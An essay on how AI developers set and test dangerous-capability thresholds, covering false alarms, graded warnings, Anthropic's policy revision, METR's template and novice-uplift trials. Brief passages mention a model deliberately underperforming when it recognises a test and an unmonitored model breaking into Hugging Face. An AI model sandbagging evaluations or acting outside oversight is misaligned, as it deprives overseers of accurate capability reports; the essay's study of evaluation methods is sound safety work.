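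Even a sceptical count leaves a large number of real flaws. Ottenheimer later reviewed Anthropic's figures for the project that gave defenders access to Mythos. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, but people had checked only 1,752 of them and judged about 1,590 (90.6%) to be real.

In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service did much worse on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and another 36 were ordinary bugs. Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The service had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the result doesn't cast much doubt on the serious exploits, but it shows why Khlaaf was right to ask for false-positive rates.

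In the next alarm, OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Less than a month later, after more tests, it had positive evidence that Astra met the threshold, although nobody outside the company had confirmed this.

The record contains one probable false alarm from 2019, unresolved biological alarms from 2025, and two cybersecurity alarms that later evidence supported. This is weak evidence that developers habitually raise false alarms. Their credibility can suffer anyway, because people respond to what they believe about past alarms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, already thinks that people should for now discount AI companies' claims "almost entirely". Research on whether false alarms actually weaken people's responses comes mostly from hospitals, industry and weather forecasting.

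The dispute also complicates the claim that developers have a motive to stay silent. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares the sceptics' view to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, with the difference that the company also has shares to sell. Both motives could be at work, since a company may gain from announcing that its model is dangerously powerful but lose from doing anything expensive about it. A pause in training is therefore better evidence that the company believes its warning than the warning itself is.

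### What a rule-in standard would require

Many of these critics accept that some AI systems are dangerous enough to regulate. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, calls self-regulation "too little, too late" and blames the argument that rules would prevent innovation. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, wants claims about danger to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Both positions are compatible with keeping thresholds and requiring a developer to demonstrate a capability in a realistic setting, compare it with what people can do using existing tools, and let outsiders check the result.

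The biologist comes closer to opposing thresholds altogether, but also asks for better evidence. Outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's biological alarms, so the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a public benchmark from the company on analyzing biological data. For one question, the model had to identify which human organ a dataset came from, but the dataset contained mouse genes. In another, the sample supposed to contain a particular contaminant showed no sign of it. The biologist found several such problems within an hour and suspected that the private tests were no better.

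If the private tests did contain errors like these, they could cause missed alarms as easily as false ones. A wrong answer key marks a capable model's correct answers as mistakes and makes it look less dangerous than it is. Poor tests are therefore a reason for independent checking, whichever standard of proof a developer uses. Publishing biological weapons tests in full could help attackers, but a developer could show them to a few trusted outsiders.

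### Proof that arrives too late

The main objection to a rule-in standard is that conclusive evidence of a catastrophic capability may not appear until the catastrophe happens. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a blog post on AI and biology, argues that in this field "a false negative costs vastly more than a false positive", so developers shouldn't wait for certainty.

Supporters of a rule-in standard can partly answer this objection, because testers can gather positive evidence without waiting for a disaster. They can, without attacking anyone, count the working exploits a model writes, and they can watch novices carry out harmless laboratory procedures that resemble dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, such evidence can come quickly. If OpenAI had waited for it with Astra, the company would have raised the alarm a few weeks later than it did, but still before the model's release.

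Waiting can be dangerous even while a model is still being tested. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Positive evidence is harder to get in biology because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, in which a novice would build and release a pathogen. The substitutes are slow, and Anthropic has found that more powerful models can arrive before a laboratory study ends. The biologist says it would be alarming if a model that couldn't do high-school chemistry one day could order ingredients, direct workers and make sarin gas the next. But small improvements could lead to the same ability without any one step looking alarming.

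The cost-ratio rule shows how much supporters of waiting would have to establish. In the earlier example, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the trigger is about 2%. If nine in ten attackers could switch to a rival's model, safeguards would prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the trigger would rise to 17%. If lost credibility also made a false alarm twice as bad, the trigger would rise to 29%. Even with both of these assumptions in favour of waiting, the developer should act well before the capability is more likely than not. Waiting for a probability of 80% would make sense only if a false alarm were much worse than a miss. That could be true of a years-long halt to development over a modest danger, but it is implausible for a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs and guards against an epidemic.

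## The case for graded warnings instead of a single line

Adding a classifier requires much less evidence than halting development for years, so a single threshold that triggers both will be wrong for at least one of them. Supporters of graded warnings want developers to start less burdensome responses when a dangerous capability is merely possible, and to save more burdensome ones for when it is probable.

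They also object that a yes-or-no alarm throws away information. A developer that reports only "not reached" tells outsiders the same thing whether it puts the probability at 1% or 40%. Researchers made this complaint about cockpit warnings long before anyone applied it to AI. Colcombe (2006) wrote in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* that a two-state alarm "leaves the human with few options regarding when, or if, to respond". After two and a half years of using capability thresholds, Anthropic said it had found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

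### Three responses to the same evidence

Suppose a developer can respond to a possible danger by monitoring the model's use more closely, by adding classifiers, or by withholding the model. The table gives each response an invented burden, which serves no purpose if the model is safe. It also shows how much harm the response would prevent if the model is dangerous, beyond what the less burdensome responses prevent. The cost-ratio rule turns these two numbers into a trigger probability. The cut-off scores are for the earlier two-curve test, with 5% of models dangerous.

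| Response | Burden if the model is safe | Extra harm prevented if it is dangerous | Trigger probability | Cut-off score | Dangerous models covered | Safe models burdened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 140 | 0.7% | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Classifiers | 20 | 380 | 5% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Withholding the model | 300 | 300 | 50% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| All three at a single threshold | 321 | 820 | 28% | 2 | 50% | 2% |

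With a single threshold for the whole package, half of the dangerous models get no protection, not even monitoring, which adds almost no burden. With separate triggers, nearly all of them get monitoring and most get classifiers, and the developer also withholds fewer safe models. Over 1,000 models, the total loss falls from about 27,400 units to about 18,800 because the developer makes fuller use of the score from the same test.

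Few developers attach every response to one threshold. OpenAI has High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind has alerts below its critical levels. The practical dispute is over how many steps to have, what should trigger them and whether the developer must then act.

### Warning levels at measurable bottlenecks

Thresholds for biological weapons usually describe an end state, such as a team completing a novel weapon with a model's help. A developer needs evidence about the whole path to the weapon to conclude that a model has reached such a threshold, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to one step where the model fails or the evidence is unclear. This makes developers more likely to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold, even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

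Suppose building a weapon takes five steps, and the developer is 80% confident that the model can help enough with each one. If the steps are independent, the developer can be only 33% confident that the model can help enough with all five. Even with 90% confidence in each step, that figure rises only to 59%.

How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. A 33% chance would be more than enough to raise an alarm under a rule-out standard. Anthropic also offset the problem by giving Mythos 5 the safeguards for a threshold it judged the model had not reached, but it decided this case by case.

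One remedy is to keep the end-state thresholds and add warning levels below them:

1. The developer breaks the path to a weapon into steps and identifies the bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. It treats knowing what to do separately from being able to do it.
2. For each bottleneck it picks something it can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model.
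3. Before testing, it commits to the results that will trigger a warning and to the response that will follow.
4. If a result reaches that level, the developer responds or explains publicly why it has not.

Bottleneck warnings make a partial result a reason to act, even if the missing parts would be a reason not to act under an end-state threshold. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, novices with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A developer using bottleneck warnings might have increased monitoring in response, without declaring that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

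More warning levels also mean more false warnings. If a developer tests five bottlenecks and each test has a 10% false alarm rate, a safe model has a 41% chance of setting off at least one. That is tolerable only if responding to a single warning puts little burden on the developer. The scheme also depends on experts identifying the right bottlenecks, because making one step easier adds little danger if another still stops nearly everyone.

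### A cheap screen before an expensive test

A developer can also grade its testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposes roughly this sequence:

1. The developer runs inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It sets the cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.
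2. If the model reaches any one of the cut-offs, or if the developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, thorough testing begins.
3. Testers look for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do but that this model cannot, even after fine-tuning and with the best available tools. They might also watch non-experts attempt harmless tasks that call for the skills used in making weapons, with and without the model.
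4. If the developer cannot rule the capability out, it adds safeguards, and it halts development and deployment if necessary until they are ready.

Suppose the screen consists of three independent benchmarks, each with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. A dangerous model gets through only if all three miss it, so the screen's sensitivity is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%. A safe model has to pass all three to avoid a false alarm, so the screen's false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27.1%.

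The thorough test has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. If its errors are independent of the screen's, the two stages together catch 89% of dangerous models (0.992 × 0.90) and falsely flag 2.7% of safe ones (0.271 × 0.10). The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with a miss counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. In the last row, the thorough test has a lower cut-off, which raises its sensitivity to 98% and its false alarm rate to 30%.

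| Procedure | Thorough tests needed | Missed alarms | False alarms | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test for every model | 1,000 | 5 | 95 | 345 |
| Screen, then thorough test | 307 | 5.4 | 26 | 294 |
| Screen, then thorough test with a lower cut-off | 307 | 1.4 | 77 | 147 |

The screen removes more than two thirds of the expensive testing and most of the false alarms, while adding very few misses. This lets the developer use a more sensitive thorough test. METR's template is closest to the last row because it uses a rule-out standard at the thorough stage.

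These results depend heavily on the benchmarks making different mistakes. If all three missed the same dangerous models, the screen would catch only 80% of all dangerous models.

A screen is also useless once every model scores above its cut-off. On BioLP-Bench, one of the biology benchmarks in the template, experts average 38.4%, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 33% in 2024. If the cut-off were well below those scores, any leading model today would go straight to thorough testing. METR intended the screen for developers who are further behind, and warns that the later stages of its template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

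The template has another form of grading that would suit leading developers better. For each dangerous capability, the developer publishes a score below which it is confident that a model lacks the capability, and a higher score it would expect from a model that has it. The developer openly treats any score in between as ambiguous, and it doesn't count as a pass.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

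In February 2026, Anthropic used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for cases where a model had clearly approached a threshold but the company could not tell whether the model had crossed it. Biology was its main example.

According to Anthropic, this ambiguity was one of three problems that together led it to restructure its policy. The ambiguity weakened the public case for action, the political climate was against regulation, and the safeguards Anthropic had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

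Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels of protection so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead it gave up several things:

- It dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.
- It no longer specified increasingly strict tiers of safeguards for future models. It had come to consider a fixed list of controls "overly rigid".
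- Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the whole industry, where it had been a commitment of Anthropic's own.
- It removed an early threshold for automated AI research, which a model would have reached by fully replacing an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The remaining threshold requires a model to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

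The last change removed the lower of two steps, which made the policy less graded. In the new policy, Anthropic conceded that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time use a different kind of grading. In each report, the company argues for an overall level of risk rather than judging only whether a model has crossed a line. Its staff first describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They then present the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the risk that remains from each threat and overall. Finally, the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Other employees review the draft for weaknesses before executives approve it.

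Unlike a single threshold, a report of this kind can distinguish a dangerous model with excellent safeguards from a slightly less dangerous model with poor ones. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total given competitors' models. Each report has to cover any changes to the safeguards described in the previous one, so readers can check whether the company did what it said. But no level of risk in a report obliges Anthropic to act.

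Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reviewed the new policy for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because the reports explain Anthropic's decisions and cover some models that only its staff can use. No other leading developer was doing this in a structured way.

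Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use an exception when competitors lacked similar safeguards, which would tempt it to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option, but worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open. They also noted that Anthropic would still mostly be "grading its own homework".

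### Experiments with graded alarms

Psychologists have tested whether people make better decisions when an alarm shows how likely the danger is. In most of these experiments, participants do two tasks at once, because an alarm is most useful to someone who is busy with something else.

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do an easy or hard continuous tracking task while an alarm helped them with a separate decision. Some had a two-state alarm, and others had one with four states: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". Colcombe reports that the four-state alarm led to better decisions when the tracking was hard and did not affect the tracking itself. The experiment had only four participants.

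Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic to order supplies and decided whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. With a two-state alarm that was right 43% of the time, they acted on about 70% of alarms. Other participants had a system that split the same alerts into red alarms (88% correct) and yellow warnings (29% correct). They acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions than the group with the two-state alarm.

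When participants could check the underlying data before deciding, both groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with the graded alarm got more of its other work done. AI developers can usually run more tests before they act, so grading may do more to save them effort than to prevent errors.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four levels in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, which tested 44 students. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each system flagged 68. Students with the four-level alarm responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow ones. They made the fewest wrong decisions, followed by students with three levels and then those with two. The whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and graded alarms did not reduce the number of faulty containers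 that students missed.

The students' behaviour also suggested that they were reducing the four levels to two by treating yellow as green. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a two-state alarm with a stricter cut-off. This alarm beat every other system, including the four-level one. Although it missed more faulty containers, people trusted it enough to act on its alarms, and they missed the fewest overall.

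That result is awkward for supporters of grading, but it depends on how the experiment scored mistakes. Participants lost two points for either a miss or an unnecessary repair. By the cost-ratio rule, they should have acted only when a fault was more likely than not, so they were right to ignore yellow warnings, and the strict alarm was close to ideal. If a miss had been 50 times as bad as an unnecessary repair, ignoring a warning with an 18% chance of being true would have been a serious error.

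Graded alerts gave pilots no clear benefit in two experiments that Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. In each experiment, 12 student pilots did a simulated flying task while watching for possible collisions. A three-level alert did not make them faster or more accurate overall. In one experiment, their flying errors were about 7% larger with it than with a two-level alert. In the other, it made them less accurate at spotting possible collisions when the flying was difficult.

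The main argument for grading, the cost-ratio argument, concerns several responses with different burdens. These experiments leave it largely untested because participants had only one response to a suspected danger, such as repairing a container. Extra levels could help them only by showing when to use that response. Developers also have days or weeks to interpret a warning, while the participants had seconds. Still, participants readily ignored the lowest level when nothing obliged them to act on it, and a company under commercial pressure could do the same.

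### Discretion and commitment

Critics of graded warnings worry that they restore the discretion that thresholds were meant to remove. A developer that weighs all the evidence and responds in proportion can nearly always justify carrying on, whereas one that has promised to stop at a single line would visibly break its promise by continuing past it.

Anthropic's restructuring of its Responsible Scaling Policy raised this concern in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In a reply to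 his post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. From 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would not have the same effect on the public.

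Separate triggers can also weaken a developer's incentive to deny that its model has crossed a threshold. In the example with three responses, a developer that admits reaching the single threshold loses 321 units at once. With separate triggers, it loses one unit at the first admission and 20 at the next, so it has much less to gain from denying either. The incentive to deny is strong again only at the last step, where the developer has to withhold the model.

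Graded warnings can also commit a developer to a specific response. Under METR's template, an outside organisation helps decide which capabilities the developer has ruled out. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting thorough tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development. Bottleneck warnings can be just as binding if the developer publishes the trigger and the response before it sees the results. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't include such advance commitments, so the objection that grading leaves the response open is much stronger against them than against grading in general.

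Outsiders can rely on a graded system only if the developer commits to the demanding steps as firmly as to the easy ones. Anthropic concluded that it could not keep the demanding commitments alone, and adding more warning levels would not have made them easier to keep.

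## How often dangerous capability tests miss or overstate

Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of dangerous capability tests against known outcomes. We therefore don't know how often the tests miss dangerous capabilities, as supporters of early alarms expect, or overstate them, as supporters of waiting expect.

To measure sensitivity, testers would need a set of models known to have the dangerous capability, and would count how many the test flags. No such set exists for biological weapons, because the experiment needed to identify those models would be unethical. When a test raises an alarm, the developer adds safeguards, so nobody finds out what would have happened without them. AI laboratories could check how often they detect a capability they have deliberately trained into a model, but Kaur found that they almost never publish the result. Hacking ability is easier to confirm,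 because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a few confirmed cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

The available evidence is therefore indirect. It concerns how much test scores change when someone elicits more of a model's capabilities, and how well scores predict what people can do with a model's help.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't draw it out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics experiments and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

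Whether a score of 41% is too low depends on who will use the model. An experienced biologist could supply the hint and get much more out of the model. A novice probably couldn't, so the low score may be fair for a threshold about novices. That would change if someone who knew which hints to give built them into a tool and shared it.

Most users are not good at eliciting a model's full abilities, so a study of people using AI can miss abilities that a more skilled user would find. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on biology problems with several leading models. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help.

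Further training can also bring out more capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. That 10-point gain is nearly half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much stronger o3. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, though few could match a leading developer's methods.

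Test scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five tries and an 88% chance in 20. Extra attempts are worth much more to attackers who can recognise a correct answer, as they often can with a hacking tool, because they need only one success. Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 4 five tries at the long virology tasks, and the model's scores would have been lower with a single try.

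Refusals can also cause misses. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one set of virology tasks, they scored each refusal as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what a safeguarded model will do, but it understates what the model could do without the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to distinguish refusals from inability. Developers can do this by testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does.

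A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the improvement that programmers noticed in 2025 to "harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. It criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI. If outsiders build a better harness after a model's release, the model could cross a threshold that testing had correctly placed it below.

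A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and better prompting won't necessarily expose this.

### What small samples can show

A model that fails all 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task might still succeed nearly 10% of the time, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate consistent with *n* straight failures is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to bring that limit down to 1%.

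Scores on a set of tasks have a similar margin of error. If a model passes a proportion *s* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √[*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*]. For a score of 80% on 50 tasks, this is about 6 percentage points, so the model's true ability could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. A model whose true ability is 80% would score below 75% about one time in five. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

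Tasks are often less independent than the formula assumes. LabBench has 20 tasks with 20 to 22 grading criteria each, or about 420 in all. If each criterion were a separate test, a score of 41% would be accurate to within about 5 points. Reilly and colleagues give a range of 34% to 48% for the top agent, or about 7 points either way. An agent that misunderstands a task will probably fail several of its criteria together, so 420 criteria provide less information than 420 separate tasks would.

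These errors occur in both directions, but their effect depends on the standard of proof. A developer that flags a model only when its score is clearly above the cut-off will miss dangerous models more often when its tests are small. Requiring a score clearly below the cut-off before clearing a model will lead to more false alarms.

### High scores that overstate the danger

Written tests can exaggerate what a model lets people do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet models of that generation gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory work. Hong and colleagues, who ran the laboratory trial, suggest one possible reason is that experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask, which follow-up questions would help or when an answer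 is wrong.

Leaked questions can raise scores without raising ability. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers ended data collection early for one of those tests. Models can learn the same questions from their training data. Developers can remove known test questions from that data, but this won't catch every paraphrase.

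A safer approach is to use unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. These are unlikely to have leaked, but unpublished results are scarce, and a small test has large sampling errors. If the score is the share of correct predictions, a score of 70% on 21 results would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

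A test can also become too easy. Once every new model passes, the test is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic's quick biology tests are nearly saturated.

Low scores on such tests could help developers rule out danger, but high scores never showed that a model could help a novice complete laboratory work. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, according to an account of the laboratory trial by one of its organisers (METR, 2026), so the tests no longer help developers rule out danger.

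Developers are building harder and more realistic replacement tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI thought tests built from images in scientific papers might miss the ambiguity of everyday results, since researchers select the images they publish. A more realistic test should raise fewer false alarms about practical skill, but it still measures a model's answers rather than a person's success.

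### METR and the shortage of hard tasks

Saturation has also affected one of the best-known measures of AI ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes about half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

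Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate of a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, this result could not have established whether the model had reached it. Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks that it can do, and the model failed too few tasks for METR to make a precise estimate.

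Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it requires working out how long people take to complete them. Cotra notes that, for long tasks, METR estimated these times more often than it measured them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer but did worse on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of those tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful.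 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Problems with checkable answers are the easiest for developers to train models on and for testers to grade. A test made up of such problems will therefore tend to overstate a model's ability in messier work. Open-ended tasks would correct this, but people have to grade them, which makes the test slower and usually smaller.

The overstatement may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a separate index of capability instead of using METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. A conversion error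 would have to be very large to account for all of it.

Tidy tasks could therefore make METR's measure too high, and the omission of good harnesses could make it too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Access to a company's internal data doesn't necessarily settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

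### Trials of novices with and without AI

The main check on overstatement is a randomised trial in which one group has AI and the other has only the internet. Two such trials used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and got very different results.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants without a scientific background worked on written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The researchers assigned each of the other 47, who had scientific and programming experience, to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

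The ratio is large partly because the novices scored so low without AI. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. A developer that sets its threshold as a multiple, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, can raise an alarm over a small absolute improvement.

Hong and colleagues tested hands-on work by giving 153 participants 39 four-hour sessions to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training, and had to work out which materials to request.

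The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks, from cell culture to producing the virus. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to do so as people without it. The 95% confidence interval was 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI seemed to help most with cell culture, where 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). However, people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, so the comparison that includes everyone is more reliable. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

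The two studies give a rough idea of how much computer-based tests overstate practical help. AI multiplied accuracy by about 4.2 at the computer, whereas the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task was about 1.4. The confidence intervals almost touch, with the first starting at 2.63 and the second ending at 2.62. Because the studies used different people, tasks and scoring, dividing a test score by three would not give a reliable estimate of the real danger.

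### How much a null result proves

A trial's statistical power, or sensitivity, is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of people without AI completed them. At that success rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

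A null result from a trial of this size is a weak basis for clearing a model. If AI had doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. With the usual 5% limit on false positives, a null result is only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds, so someone who gave a doubling a 20% chance beforehand should lower that only to about 14%. The result is stronger evidence against a tripling, and the analysis of all the tasks together is more informative than the main measure alone.

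It is weaker still as evidence about newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill.

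According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the wrong method to join them. That left only 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 in 29) instead of 21% (12 in 56).

Models had often given people the wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. Newer models also handled badly written prompts better. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work even with better advice. But the models' weaknesses were part of the barrier in 2025, and those weaknesses have shrunk.

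A positive result is more likely than a null result to hold for later models. If a trial shows that a model helps novices, its successors will probably help them too, because new models usually keep the abilities of old ones. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, the models in it were at least six months old. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants access to new models as they came out, including GPT-5, but only for the last part of the trial.

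Cybersecurity trials have the same problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Three months after it ended, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and no result from earlier models could have ruled out its hacking ability.

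METR's account of the laboratory trial proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology questions cost, and took four people more than a year. The organiser thinks experienced staff are harder to find than money. The plan also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it wouldn't work for models whose weights are published.

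Trials can also understate danger, because their results depend partly on how well participants use the AI. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so poor use of the tools may not explain much of the result.

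A developer could avoid the delay by running the experiment without human participants. Turner describes one such evaluation, by Sequitur Research, which is included in OpenAI's system card. It used a simulated laboratory to measure how much of a workflow with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. A simulation is much faster than training 153 novices, but it leaves out spills, contamination and the other ways laboratory work goes wrong.

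### Perplexity as an alarm

If capability tests saturate and trials are slow, developers might do better with a simpler indicator. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set common limits. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

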